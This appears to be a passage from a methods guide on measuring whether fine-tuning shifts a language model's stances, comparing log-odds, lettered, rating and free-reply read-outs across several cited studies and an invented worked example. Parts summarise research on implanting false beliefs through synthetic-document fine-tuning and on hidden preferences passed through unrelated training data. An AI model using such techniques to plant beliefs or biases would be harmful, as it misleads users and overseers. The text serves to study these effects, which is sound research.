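| Fill in the blank | 24.8% | 22.6% | 32.5% |
| Open answer | 26.6% | 26.6% | 34.2% |

Training on multiple choice alone raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points and the true-or-false score by about 1 point. It left the open-answer score unchanged and slightly lowered the fill-in-the-blank score, though another training run might not repeat that drop. A third copy was trained on only 30% of the questions in all four formats and the rest as multiple choice. It had the same number of examples as the multiple-choice copy but scored higher on everything except multiple choice, so the extra examples don't explain the advantage of mixed formats.

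Two other studies disagree about how much training carries over between formats. In *SATQuest* (2025), reinforcement learning on logic problems in mathematical notation barely improved a model's results on equivalent problems told as stories. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) trained models on correct reasoning for easier versions of hard problems, and they improved on the original open-ended ones. The improvement was larger when the training format required more writing. Accuracy on the original problems was 11.1% after training with four options, 15.5% with ten options and 18.9% with a blank to fill in. A lettered questionnaire is most like the four-option format, which helped least, so it may be a poor way to teach an opinion that should appear in essays.

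The researcher can test whether the training format is responsible by training a second copy of the model on the same opinions without letters. If the copy trained with letters changes mainly on the letter score and the copy trained without them changes mainly on the bare-token score, the disagreement between the measures depends on the format. If both copies show the same disagreement, something else must be causing it.

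### When both measures are right

An *artefact* is a change in the score caused by the read-out's bias. It should disappear after correcting for that bias, for example by averaging the log-odds over both orders of the options or by adding up the probabilities of an answer's different spellings. A *real difference* remains after these corrections, because the model has learned to take different sides in different settings.

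For example, a company might fine-tune a chatbot on conversations where it defends young people's rights. Afterwards, it might support votes at 16 when a user asks for its view, but answer more cautiously when a list of options makes the prompt look like a survey. Suppose the letter score falls with the options in either order and with different labels, while the bare-token score rises even when every spelling of the answers is counted and the question is reversed. If both results also hold for new wordings, the best conclusion is that training had two effects, and an average of the two scores would not describe either setting.

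Liu, Xu and colleagues found a difference between settings that one such correction didn't remove. They trained base models on survey answers that mixed the majority opinions of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in varying proportions. The models favoured the larger group more strongly than the training data did when they answered directly, but stayed close to the training mixture when they reasoned first. The exaggeration remained when the researchers used the probabilities of all the options instead of counting only the most probable answer. The two settings differed here in the size of the effect, but not in its sign.

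A control model, trained the same way on examples of the same length and format but with different opinions, helps to identify artefacts. Any change the two models share can't come from the opinions. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* paired its training runs this way, and the variation in the movement that both runs shared was 1.4 to 8.5 times as large as the effect of interest. A simple comparison with the starting model would have measured mostly that shared movement.

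Some cases remain hard to classify. Terry suggests that the sports training may have taught the models to express opinions, which would be a real change in behaviour because the starting model usually denied having any. Terry also suggests that the models may have become less coherent, which would make the new ratings closer to random answers. When Terry asked the models to explain their most surprising ratings, some defended the number and others contradicted it, so both explanations may be partly true.

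Whether a growing tendency to agree is an artefact also depends on the purpose of the study. It is an artefact if the researcher wants to know which side the model takes on the voting age. If the researcher wants to predict the reply to a user who says "The voting age should be lowered to 16, don't you think?", the tendency should be measured, because the model will write that it agrees.

### Noise around zero

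Opposite signs may also mean nothing. If fine-tuning had no effect and the errors of two measures are independent, their changes will have opposite signs half the time. The chance falls as the true change grows relative to the noise:

| True change in each measure | Chance of opposite signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 standard error | 27% |
| 2 standard errors | 4% |
| 3 standard errors | 0.3% |

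On 100 items that training didn't affect, the measures would move in opposite directions on about 50 by chance. Striking reversals on single items are therefore weak evidence unless there are more of them than chance would produce.

Reading probabilities doesn't remove all of this noise, because the result can still depend on the random seed of the training run, which determines things such as the order of the examples. In one condition of *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* with a statistically established effect, 4 of the 16 pairs of training runs moved in the wrong direction, so a researcher with only one pair could have reported the opposite result. To test for noise, researchers can repeat the training with new seeds and check whether each measure keeps its sign.

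The measures can also differ greatly in noise. In three conditions of the same study, the main preference measure moved in the expected direction but the models' answers showed no clear change. The answer-based measure varied 3.7 to 8.9 times as much from one pair of runs to the next, enough to hide an effect of the expected size. A small fall on a noisy measure is therefore no reason to doubt a small rise on a precise one.

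## What have experiments on fine-tuned models found?

No study appears to have applied all four measures to the same fine-tuned model, so nobody knows how often they disagree after fine-tuning, which two disagree most, or what most often causes the disagreement. The evidence comes from studies that compared two or three read-outs, usually of something other than a stance. In several of these studies, one score rose and another fell after the same training.

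### A preference that rarely reached the answers

The most detailed measurements come from *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. Two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of made-up words or numbers, and a judge model scored each list by the log-probability it gave that list. The researchers had given the judge a favourite animal, which the lists never named. Training then made the small models more likely to write high-scoring lists. The researchers paired each training run with another that started from the same weights but used a judge with a different favourite animal.

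The main measure resembles a bare-token log-probability with an answer prefix. The researchers took 40 questions about preferences, each followed by the start of an answer, and averaged the log-odds of one animal's name over the other's. If this average changes by $\Delta B_1$ in the run whose judge prefers the first animal and by $\Delta B_2$ in its twin, the effect is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta B_1 - \Delta B_2)$$

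A positive $S$ means that training moved the models towards their judges' favourites.

The study had 48 conditions, combining the two models with two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two conditions because the starting model wrote too few valid lists. Eighteen of the other 46 had a statistically clear shift towards the judge's animal, and none had one away from it. The shifts were small, with $S$ between 0.011 and 0.082. An $S$ of 0.035 means the odds of one name over the other differ by about 7% between the twins.

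Shifts of this size are hard to find in a model's answers. The researchers also calculated the log-odds of the names in 40 forced-choice questions, but the sign often reversed when the options swapped places, so they didn't use these scores to compare individual pairs of runs. Scores on ten open questions were usable in 21 conditions and moved clearly in three of them, each time in the same direction as the main measure.

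In 12 conditions, the researchers sampled answers and counted which animal the model chose. In two of them, the model chose the judge's animal more often, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points (half the difference between the twins). Neither increase is statistically significant after correcting for the 12 tests, and one of the two conditions isn't among the 18 with a clear shift in log-odds. The study is therefore good evidence that training changed the log-odds, but weak evidence that it changed any choices.

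The form of the name partly explains the gap. In a condition with shrews and cuttlefish, the main measure moved towards the judge's animal, but the sampled answers moved 0.6 points away from it. The log-odds of the capitalised names barely changed (−0.007), while those of the lower-case names moved by 0.19 against the judge's animal. In a condition with warblers and slugs, one of the two in which choices moved towards the judge's animal, the log-odds of the capitalised singular rose by 0.18 and those of the plural fell by 0.17. Direct answers used the singular, so a researcher who measured only the plural would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

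Saturation also affected the results. In one condition, the Qwen model's forced-choice log-odds rose by 0.12 with no change in its choices, on questions where its choice was already settled. In another, a smaller rise of 0.10 came with a change in choices, on questions where the model was close to undecided.

Counting refusals as choices could have produced a false result. Between 22% and 25% of the starting models' answers declined to choose but named both animals, as in "I don't have a preference for either warblers or slugs". A program that counts the first animal named would record each of these as a choice. In a condition with elephants and tigers, training changed the share of answers that mentioned a given animal first by 1.8 points, but didn't change the share of direct answers that chose each animal. The researchers avoided the error by counting only answers that began with an animal's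 name.

### Scores that moved in opposite directions

The same study repeated the experiment with answer styles instead of animals. The judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and their twins favored polite, gentle or neutral ones. Each of the 12 conditions had 40 pairs of runs. The main measure was now the log-odds of words such as "rude" and "polite" in sentences where the model described its own style, and the study again included forced-choice and open questions.

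In one condition, where the Qwen model wrote lists of numbers for a judge that favored rudeness, the measures moved in opposite directions. The model's log-odds of describing itself as rude fell relative to the twin run, by about half a standard deviation across the pairs, while its forced-choice and open-question scores rose by up to 1.15 and 0.65 standard deviations. All three effects were statistically clear at some stage of training, though not necessarily the same one, so the conflict isn't just noise around zero. In another condition, the main measure and the open-question score each changed sign during training, so the result depended on when they were measured. The models are small, and the implied changes in choice were at most one percentage point.

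*Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) reports a larger set of reversals. Its models predict what shoppers will do, such as whether a customer will use a coupon, so the study doesn't measure a model's own stance. The authors also work at Amity, a company that trains such models. But the study kept the model and the facts in the prompt the same and changed only how the researchers obtained the answer. In the "scored" version, they read the probability of YES straight after the question. In the "generated" version, the model first wrote two to four sentences of reasoning and the researchers then read the probability of YES in the same way, so neither version is a free-text answer.

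The study measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a customer who acted gets a higher score than one who didn't. Guessing gives 50%. The scored version did better in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, with gaps from −2.2 to +14.5 points. In one combination, the generated version made the same prediction for all 380 customers, so there is no gap to report. Another used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose token probabilities aren't available, so the researchers instead compared giving a number first with writing prose first.

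For each of three tasks, the researchers tested the untuned model and several fine-tuned versions. Subtracting the untuned model's AUC from each fine-tuned version's gives the change under each read-out, in points:

| Task | Training | Scored | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery coupons | Many tasks, answer first | +10.6 | +6.9 |
| Grocery coupons | Invented personas | +3.5 | −8.2 |
| Grocery coupons | Many tasks, with reasoning | +13.0 | −2.9 |
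| Online vouchers | Many tasks, answer first | +2.7 | −3.2 |
| Online vouchers | Invented personas | +2.7 | −9.3 |
| Online vouchers | Many tasks, with reasoning | +4.6 | −5.4 |
| US coupon campaigns | Same task, answer first | +2.2 | +3.1 |
| US coupon campaigns | Many tasks, with reasoning | +0.4 | −4.9 |

In six of the eight rows, fine-tuning improved the scored predictions and made the generated ones worse. Anyone looking only at the generated answers would have concluded that most of this training had failed. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, since the researchers found that changing the serving software alone could move the AUC by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The falls of 8.2 and 9.3 points are less likely to be noise.

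Even training that included written reasoning made the answers after reasoning worse. Kraisingkorn and colleagues suggest that the written reasons lead the model away from its best evidence. On grocery coupons, the best single predictor was how often the customer had used coupons before. The scored predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with this history, but the correlation was only 0.31 for predictions that the model trained with reasoning made after writing its explanation. This is a pattern across a few models, so it doesn't prove the cause. However, a separate test on the voucher task changed only whether the decision came before or after the reasoning, and found an 8.7-point advantage for deciding first.

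The two read-outs could also differ in the level of their predictions while giving a similar order. On grocery coupons, the model trained on many tasks to answer first gave YES an average probability of 0.76 in the scored version and 0.21 after reasoning, compared with a true rate of 0.20. Its AUC was almost the same in both (69.7% and 68.2%). If stance scores behaved the same way, two measures might both show more support for votes at 16 than for compulsory voting, but one might show support for both policies and the other opposition to both.

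Changing only the scoring formula can change whether fine-tuning appears to raise or lower a score, as *From Retrieval to Weights* found with knowledge questions. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for each of 150 people, using the web pages that person had visited. On a small set of control questions, the fine-tuned copies had chance-level accuracy when the researchers read the option letters. When they scored the text of the options instead, the copies reached at least 70%, against 50% for the starting model.

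They then tested whether each copy was right on the general-knowledge questions that its own person had got right, and wrong on those the person had got wrong. They scored the option texts in two ways, by the average log-probability per token and by the same average after subtracting its value under a neutral prompt:

| Scoring rule | Starting model | Fine-tuned copies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
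| Average per token | 41.2% | 47.4% | +6.1 points |
| Corrected by neutral prompt | 50.3% | 47.0% | −3.3 points |

Both changes are statistically significant. They have opposite signs because the two rules score the starting model differently. The rules agree almost exactly on the fine-tuned copies, so checking them only on those models would not have revealed a problem with either. The researchers treated the corrected rule as their main one.

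### Wider ratings and contradictory explanations

Terry used ratings to test whether fine-tuning a model to favour certain sports teams would change its political opinions. He fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one on 98 examples that named a favourite team from a coastal US state, and the other on 99 examples that named a team from the South. He expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative. He tested this with nine questions, such as how much the model supported gay marriage, each with an answer from 0 to 9.

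The starting model gave a single digit more than 95% probability on eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned copies spread their probability more widely, and on some questions the centre of the ratings moved by several points. But the two copies' ratings were usually similar, and neither copy had become clearly liberal or conservative. Both showed more support for gun rights and for abortion than the starting model did.

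Since the copies learned opposite regional preferences, most of the change must come from something the two datasets had in common. Both consisted of very short answers to questions about the model's own preferences, which fits either of Terry's explanations: that the copies became more willing to state opinions, or that they became less coherent.

Terry chose ratings far from the starting model's, put each one into the conversation as the model's own reply, and asked for an explanation 50 times. The starting model was almost certain to rate its support for gay marriage at 9, but the fine-tuned copies sometimes gave it a 1. Some of the southern copy's explanations defended this rating ("The choice of 1 was to show that I do not support gay marriage"). Others withdrew it ("My response should have been a 9") or contradicted it ("Marriage equality is a basic human right"). The coastal copy was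 less coherent overall. It once explained a 9 for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

When Terry asked the fine-tuned copies about ratings that matched the starting model's usual answers, such as 9 for gay marriage, they gave roughly the same mixture of sound and confused explanations as they did for surprising ratings. The starting model almost always justified its rating. This difference supports the idea that the copies had become incoherent.

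There are two reasons to doubt that all of the change was noise. First, the starting model rated its support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 5, while both copies often rated it at 0. If the copies' ratings had only become more random, their average would have stayed near 5, because random ratings average 4.5. However, a damaged model might also favour 0 for no reason. Second, the explanations are an imperfect test of the ratings. Four training passes through about 100 one-line answers could have made the copies worse at writing explanations without affecting their ratings, and Terry sometimes asked them to defend ratings they would rarely have given.

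The study trained each copy once and asked each question in one wording, with the scale in one direction. A third copy trained on short factual answers, such as the names of capital cities, would help show whether the spread in political ratings came from the short format or from learning to express preferences. If the third copy's ratings spread just as widely, the short format would be the likely cause.

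### Scoring whole replies

In the broadest recent study, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and compared the probabilities of complete sentences. They made six copies of each model and trained each copy on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each copy's reactions all came from one belief about oneself, either that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

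The test had 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice, so the models did not have to write anything. The main results use 60 of these situations, which tested things the training questions had not asked about, such as how the model would explain an event or cope with it. Before training, the models chose the reply that matched a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training on that belief, they chose it 31% to 41% of the time, and the rate rose in all ten models.

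For the belief in being worthy, much of the increase also appeared in control copies trained on emotionally neutral reactions. In three models, neutral training raised the share of "worthy" replies by 13.9 to 24.4 percentage points, and the "worthy" copies were only 5.0 to 16.7 points above the controls.

The result also depended on the scoring formula. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something." This reduced the shift towards the trained belief from more than 20 points to 6.1. The copies still moved towards replies with the same tone as the trained belief, but among the three beliefs with that tone, they chose the trained one 35.9% of the time, barely above the 33.3% expected by chance.

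This could mean that the copies simply learned to produce a certain kind of sentence, which became more probable after any prompt. It could also mean that they acquired a general belief, which we would expect to affect their replies to "Say something." as well. In the second case, the correction removes part of what the researchers were trying to measure. The same problem would arise if a model trained to campaign for votes at 16 began to raise the subject unprompted. Its answers to the neutral prompt would also change, and subtracting that change would make the growth in support look smaller.

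Ratings gave less specific results than whole replies. The researchers gave two of the models standard questionnaires about self-esteem, loneliness and confidence in their own abilities, and read the probability of each rating. Each fine-tuned copy's ratings moved in the direction of its trained belief, negative or positive, but mostly failed to show which belief it was. For each of the three pairs of opposite beliefs, the matching questionnaire should have changed most, but this happened for none of the pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and one in Qwen3 8B. With a likelihood-based read-out, it happened for two of the three in each model. The researchers added that analysis later, so it is weaker evidence, but it suggests that the ratings had lost information.

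The training also affected answers to factual questions. When the researchers added "I don't know" as an option, the "incapable" copies gave it 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" copies did, on questions that both had answered correctly without it. This supports the claim that training changed more than the wording of replies. But this result is also a probability and not a written answer, so the study doesn't show how often a user would read "I don't know".

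The training prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When the researchers removed that description or replaced it with "You are a helpful assistant", the shift in the ten models fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size but kept its direction in every model. A test that repeats the training prompt can therefore overstate the shift an ordinary user would notice.

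### Training directly on the letters' probabilities

Some researchers use a read-out as the training target. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, wanted models to predict how different groups of Americans answer opinion polls. Each prompt described a group, such as people who live in the South, and ended with a lettered question. Training then adjusted the letters' probabilities to match the shares of the group that had chosen each option. The training loss for one question was

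$$D = \sum_{a} p_H(a)\,\log\frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

where $p_H(a)$ is the share of people who chose option $a$ and $p_\theta(a)$ is the model's probability for its letter. The loss is 0 when the two distributions are the same, and it grows quickly when the model gives a very low probability to an answer that many people chose.

Suppose 35% of a group supports voting at 16 and 65% opposes it, but the model gives the letter for support a probability of 0.60. The loss is 0.127. If training reduces it to 0, the letter log-odds of support fall from 0.41 to −0.62. The score has changed sign, but the model has only learned what this group thinks. Its own stance when the prompt describes no group could be unchanged.

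The researchers fine-tuned the models on 3,229 questions and tested them on others. They measured the error by the *Wasserstein distance*, which counts how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the model's answers into the group's. On about 500 poll questions, giving every option the same probability produced a distance of 0.178. Llama 2 7B did hardly better before fine-tuning, at 0.173, but improved to 0.106 afterwards. Llama 3 70B improved from 0.138 to 0.094. Different samples of the same respondents differed by only 0.031, so the models remained well short of the best possible result. The gains carried over to questions from another organisation's survey, on which Llama 3 70B improved from 0.160 to 0.096.

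Suh and colleagues show that fine-tuning can change the letters' probabilities in a controlled way, and that the change extends to new questions. Their main test measures the same letter probabilities that the training adjusted, so it can't show whether the models would also describe a group's opinions more accurately in an essay or give different ratings. Measuring letter probabilities after training on them is likely to show a larger change than the other measures would.

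### Does the change survive a challenge?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts by fine-tuning models on artificial documents that treated them as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared this training with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that supplied the same false claim. A multiple-choice score doesn't reliably show whether a model was trained on the claim or only prompted with it, because telling a model to pretend that something is true can raise its score without any training.

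The researchers used 24 false claims and several tests. In one test, the model estimated a quantity that depended only indirectly on the claim, such as a bakery's oven maintenance budget, since ovens wear out differently at a higher temperature. Both the fine-tuned and the prompted models used the false temperature in their reasoning, so free text alone didn't distinguish them either.

The researchers asked the models to criticise a text that contained the false claim, and had them debate another model that argued against it. Under these challenges, the prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it. In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen3 32B model still gave the wrong baking temperature after almost 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Training was less successful with claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, and the fine-tuned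 models abandoned these more easily.

Slocum and colleagues also used *probes*, simple classifiers that sort statements into true and false based on a model's internal activations. Probes trained on ordinary facts classed the false claims as true after both prompting and fine-tuning. But probes whose training data included some of the implanted claims could pick out most of the others as false. The exceptions were some of the most plausible claims, about events near the end of the period covered by the model's original training data. Probe results, like questionnaire results, therefore depend on how the researcher designs the test.

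The result of challenging a fine-tuned model is harder to interpret for stances than for facts. When a model gives up a false baking temperature, it is returning to something it learned earlier, and the researcher knows which answer is right. But if it stops supporting votes at 16 after a user argues against them, it might be responding to the argument or just giving way to the user. To tell whether the training had a weak effect or the model tends to give way whenever it is challenged, the researcher has to put the same arguments to the starting model, and challenge both models from each side of the question.

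## Which measure should you use, and what should you do when they disagree?

The right measure depends on what the researcher wants to find out. For each of four common purposes, the table below lists a first measure and a second one with a different main bias.

| Purpose | Main measure | Second measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a small effect of training | Bare-token log-odds, from a question and its opposite | Letter log-odds, averaged over both orders | Both detect small shifts. A pull towards "no" can distort the first, and a pull towards A the second. |
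| Predicting what users will read | Free replies to realistic requests, labelled by a judge | Forced choice with a neutral option | Users see replies, but the judge may mislabel them. A simple program can score the choices. |
| Comparing closed models that hide probabilities | Forced choice, sampled in both orders | Likert ratings of a statement and its negation, with words as labels | Both need only text. Position lock can distort the choices, and acquiescence the ratings. |
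| Testing base models | Bare-token log-odds after an unfinished text | Log-probabilities of whole sentences for and against | Neither relies on the model following instructions. The second doesn't depend on the words Yes and No. |

Both measures in the first row depend on how the reply begins, so the researcher should also read a sample of full replies.

To predict what users will read, a researcher needs replies to several kinds of request. The weak point is the judge that rates those replies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-ratings with ratings of 2,500 of their replies. It used human ratings as its main standard because language-model judges might share biases with the models they rate. It also used judge models, but none rated replies from its own company's models.

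A closed model can change without notice, and its behaviour depends on how the researcher accesses it. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* repeated one test of Claude Opus 4.8 after eight days. With the dilemmas in Korean, the model reasoned before answering in 127 of 720 draws the first time and 150 of 717 the second, a difference that could easily be chance. But it reasoned in 562 of 720 draws when the same dilemmas were in English. An audit should therefore name the model version, the access route, the language and the reasoning setting. When comparing two models, the study counts them as disagreeing on an item only if one picks an option in more than 60% of draws and the other picks it in less than 40%. This cautious rule prevents position lock from creating a false disagreement.

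With base models, the main risk is having too little to measure. *STONIC* found that ratings reliably predicted choices in 10 of its 35 model configurations, all of them instruction-tuned, and 18 gave too few usable answers for the test. To distinguish a changed preference from a refusal to express it, Karanikolopoulos (2026), in *Measuring Preferences and Biases in Large Language Models*, compared next-token probabilities from base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and also collected free replies from the tuned ones. Suppose the probability of supporting votes at 16 is 0.70 in the base model and 0.65 in the tuned one, but only 20% of the tuned model's free replies support it, because most of the others decline to answer. Of the total fall of 0.50, only 0.05 looks like a change of preference. Karanikolopoulos studied social stereotypes and found that the tuned models were less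 openly stereotypical, but their underlying preferences hadn't always changed.

### A protocol for testing fine-tuning

1. State the quantity of interest, for example "the change in how far the model supports votes at 16 when a user asks it directly". That wording already rules out an essay or a political questionnaire as the main evidence.

2. Fix the main measure, and the direction that counts as support, before looking at any results. Write down the prompts, the answer words that count and the rule for refusals as well. If a researcher tests four independent measures at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%.

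3. Ask in both orders and both wordings. Didenko and colleagues kept the order of the options fixed in their main run. A later check could identify the position of the side that counted towards the score on 141 of their 225 items, and it was the second option on 129 of those. A model that merely liked second options would have seemed to hold the values in question. If the budget is tight, cut the number of repeats instead of the second order. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

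4. Record the answer mass, the refusals and the position lock for every model. Decide in advance how much lock is acceptable, and compare the result with the amount that chance would produce. With few draws, failing to find a lock is weak evidence that there is none.

5. Include items whose direction is known. These can be factual questions in the same format, with the right answers spread evenly over the letters. It also helps to instruct the starting model to support votes at 16 and check that every score rises. A measure that misses so large a change will probably miss a smaller one.

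6. Train a control model on neutral data in the same format, with the same number and length of examples. *From Retrieval to Weights* shows how much a control can matter. Fine-tuning on one person's web pages raised the average log-probability per token of that person's unseen pages by 0.380, but it also raised the figure for other people's pages by about 0.273. Only the remaining 0.107 was specific to the person.

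7. Repeat the training with new seeds, each time with its own control, and calculate the uncertainty from these pairs. Repeated draws from one model aren't independent evidence. Didenko and colleagues drew most of their models' answers 30 times per item at temperature 0, and the repeats were almost identical. Treating them as 6,750 separate observations would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

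8. Report every measure, including any that showed nothing or moved the wrong way.

If $S_T$, $S_C$ and $S_0$ are the scores of the trained, control and starting models, the effect of the opinions in the training data is

$$E = (S_T - S_0) - (S_C - S_0) = S_T - S_C$$

The starting score cancels out, but it's still worth measuring. Without it, you can't tell, for example, whether an effect of 0.3 came from the trained model's score rising by 0.3 or the control's falling by 0.3.

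### Crossing several issues with several measures

Agreement between measures on a single issue is hard to interpret, because it could come from the stance or from a bias that the measures share. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to separate the two. They regarded every psychological test as a combination of a trait and a method, so they recommended measuring several traits by several methods and correlating all the scores. In stance research, the traits are issues and the methods are read-outs:

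| | Same read-out | Different read-outs |
|---|---|---|
| Same issue | Shows how reliable the score is | Should be clearly above zero, and above both cells in the row below |
| Different issues | High values suggest a bias in the read-out | Should usually be lowest |

Campbell and Fiske also expected the relations between traits to follow the same pattern under every method. For example, if models that support votes at 16 also tend to support postal voting under one read-out, they should do so under the others.

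Many published tests failed these requirements. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and also took a word-association test designed to measure the same traits. The scores depended far more on the method than on the trait, since the peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13.

Random error could explain some of that gap. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, criticise the original approach for using raw correlations, which mix error with real disagreement. The classic correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

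$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}}$$

The peer ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82 and the word-association test only 0.28, so correcting for measurement error raises the correlation between them from 0.13 to 0.27. The same correction raises the correlation between courtesy and honesty from 0.74 to 0.91, so measurement error doesn't explain the gap between the two correlations. Marsh and colleagues recommend asking several questions for each combination of trait and method so that a statistical model can estimate the error. In a stance study, that means using several wordings of each item under each read-out.

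Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same logic to 56 tests of AI models, using results from 53 models. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing an answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped formats only by whether a language model judged the answers, the effect of the subject disappeared. In another analysis, scores for racial and gender bias from the same test were more alike than scores for the same kind of bias from different tests.

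The ratio depends on how the researchers sorted the formats, and general ability may make a model do well on many tests. Each test also came with its own questions and format, so questions and formats weren't fully crossed. A stance researcher can avoid this last problem by measuring every issue with every read-out.

The number of models is usually a greater obstacle. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. A study of fine-tuning may have only a few models, but it can apply the same reasoning to a table of effects, with a row for each issue and a column for each read-out. If training changed the stance on the voting age, that row should stand out under every read-out. If training changed a bias, one column should stand out on every issue. With $s_i$ for the change in stance on issue $i$ and $b_m$ for the change in the bias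 of read-out $m$, the simplest model is

$$E_{im} = s_i + b_m$$

On issues that training shouldn't affect, $s_i$ is 0, so the average effect on those issues estimates $b_m$. If the letter score rises by 0.40 on the voting age and by an average of 0.35 on ten unrelated issues, only 0.05 of the rise is specific to the voting age.

This subtraction works only if the chosen issues are unrelated. Training that makes a model favour young people's rights in general may also change its stance on the drinking age, and subtracting that change would hide part of the effect. Campbell and Fiske acknowledged that a bias in one study, such as the tendency to agree, may be the trait of interest in another.

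### Interpreting a disagreement

| What moved | What didn't move, or reversed | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Sampled picks | The effect is small, or the picks are saturated | Calculate the draws needed, and look at items near 50% |
| Letter score in one order | Reversed in the other order | A new letter or position bias | Average the log-odds over both orders, and look for the same shift on unrelated items |
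| Bare-token score | Letter score and ratings | A new spelling, a new way of opening replies, or a pull towards "yes" or "no" | Add up all spellings, ask the opposite question and compare the answer mass |
| Rating of one statement | Choice between two policies | A change in acquiescence | Rate the negated statement |
| Most common rating | Mean rating reversed | A wider or narrower spread of ratings | Compare the shares of replies at or above each rating |
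| All short-answer measures | Free replies | The model still writes balanced replies, or the judge misses the change | Count the replies that take a side, and have people label a sample |
| Free replies | Short-answer measures | A change of tone, or a stance that appears only in longer writing | Compare with the control model, and try other kinds of request |
| Bare-token score, with all spellings and both questions | Letter score reversed, in both orders and with new labels | Different stances in different settings | Test new wordings, and train a second copy without lettered examples |

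Before using the table, the researcher should check that each change is larger than its own noise. It then makes sense to start with checks that need no new data, such as adding up the probabilities of an answer's different spellings or averaging over the orders of the options. Checks that need new prompts take more work, and those that need new training runs take the most.

Several causes can operate at once. If adding up the spellings removes half of a disagreement, the other half still needs an explanation.

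### A worked example

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on short replies that support votes at 16. The quantity of interest is the change in its support when a user asks directly, and the main measure is the bare-token log-odds. There are eight training runs, each paired with a control run on neutral replies in the same format. The researcher then repeats the whole experiment with a second starting model. These are invented results:

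| Measure | First model, uncorrected change | First model, effect (95% interval) | Second model, effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare-token log-odds | +0.60 | +0.35 (0.15 to 0.55) | +0.22 (−0.06 to 0.50) |
| Letter log-odds | −0.50 | +0.28 (0.06 to 0.50) | −0.31 (−0.58 to −0.04) |
| Forced choice | −0.24 | +0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26) | −0.09 (−0.25 to 0.07) |
| Likert rating | −0.10 | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.15) | +0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10) |
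| Free replies | – | +0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.11) |

The uncorrected change comes from one wording and one order of the options. The effect is the average over both wordings or both orders, minus the same average for the control. The first two rows are in log-odds and the others are on a scale from −1 to 1.

In the first model, the uncorrected bare-token score shows growing support, while the other three short-answer measures show falling support. The letter log-odds of Agree fall by 0.50 when it is option A but rise by 1.10 when it is option B, an average rise of 0.30. This difference shows a drift towards answering B. The control models drift by about the same amount, so the format of the training examples probably caused it. The drift also lowered the forced choice. The ratings of the statement and its negation drop by 0.20 and 0.48 points, so the model has become less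 inclined to agree with anything. Because the negation's rating drops more, the corrected rating also shows growing support.

The main measure now has a clear effect of 0.35, which would raise the probability of Yes from 50% to 59%. The letter score and the rating agree with it. The forced-choice result doesn't conflict with them. Its interval includes zero, but it also includes 0.14, roughly what a letter effect of 0.28 should produce in a nearly undecided model. Suppose also that no measure moves by more than 0.04 on average across ten unrelated issues. The researcher can then conclude that training modestly increased the model's support for votes at 16 in answer to direct questions. The study found no change in free replies, but it can't rule out an effect as large as 0.15.

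The second model's results don't support that conclusion. The interval for its main measure includes zero, and its letter score moves clearly in the opposite direction. When the researcher changes the labels from A and B to X and Y, the letter effect becomes +0.12. Across six new wordings of the question, the fine-tuned model's bare-token score varies from −0.6 to 0.7, with each value measured precisely. The answer mass is high and the items with known answers come out right, so the read-outs are working. The only defensible conclusion is "no stable stance detected".

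*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) takes the stricter view that such instability is a sign the measure captures a statistical artefact. In this example, the model could also have different stances in different settings, but six wordings aren't enough to identify a pattern. If the starting model's scores vary just as much, there is no reason to attribute the variation to training.

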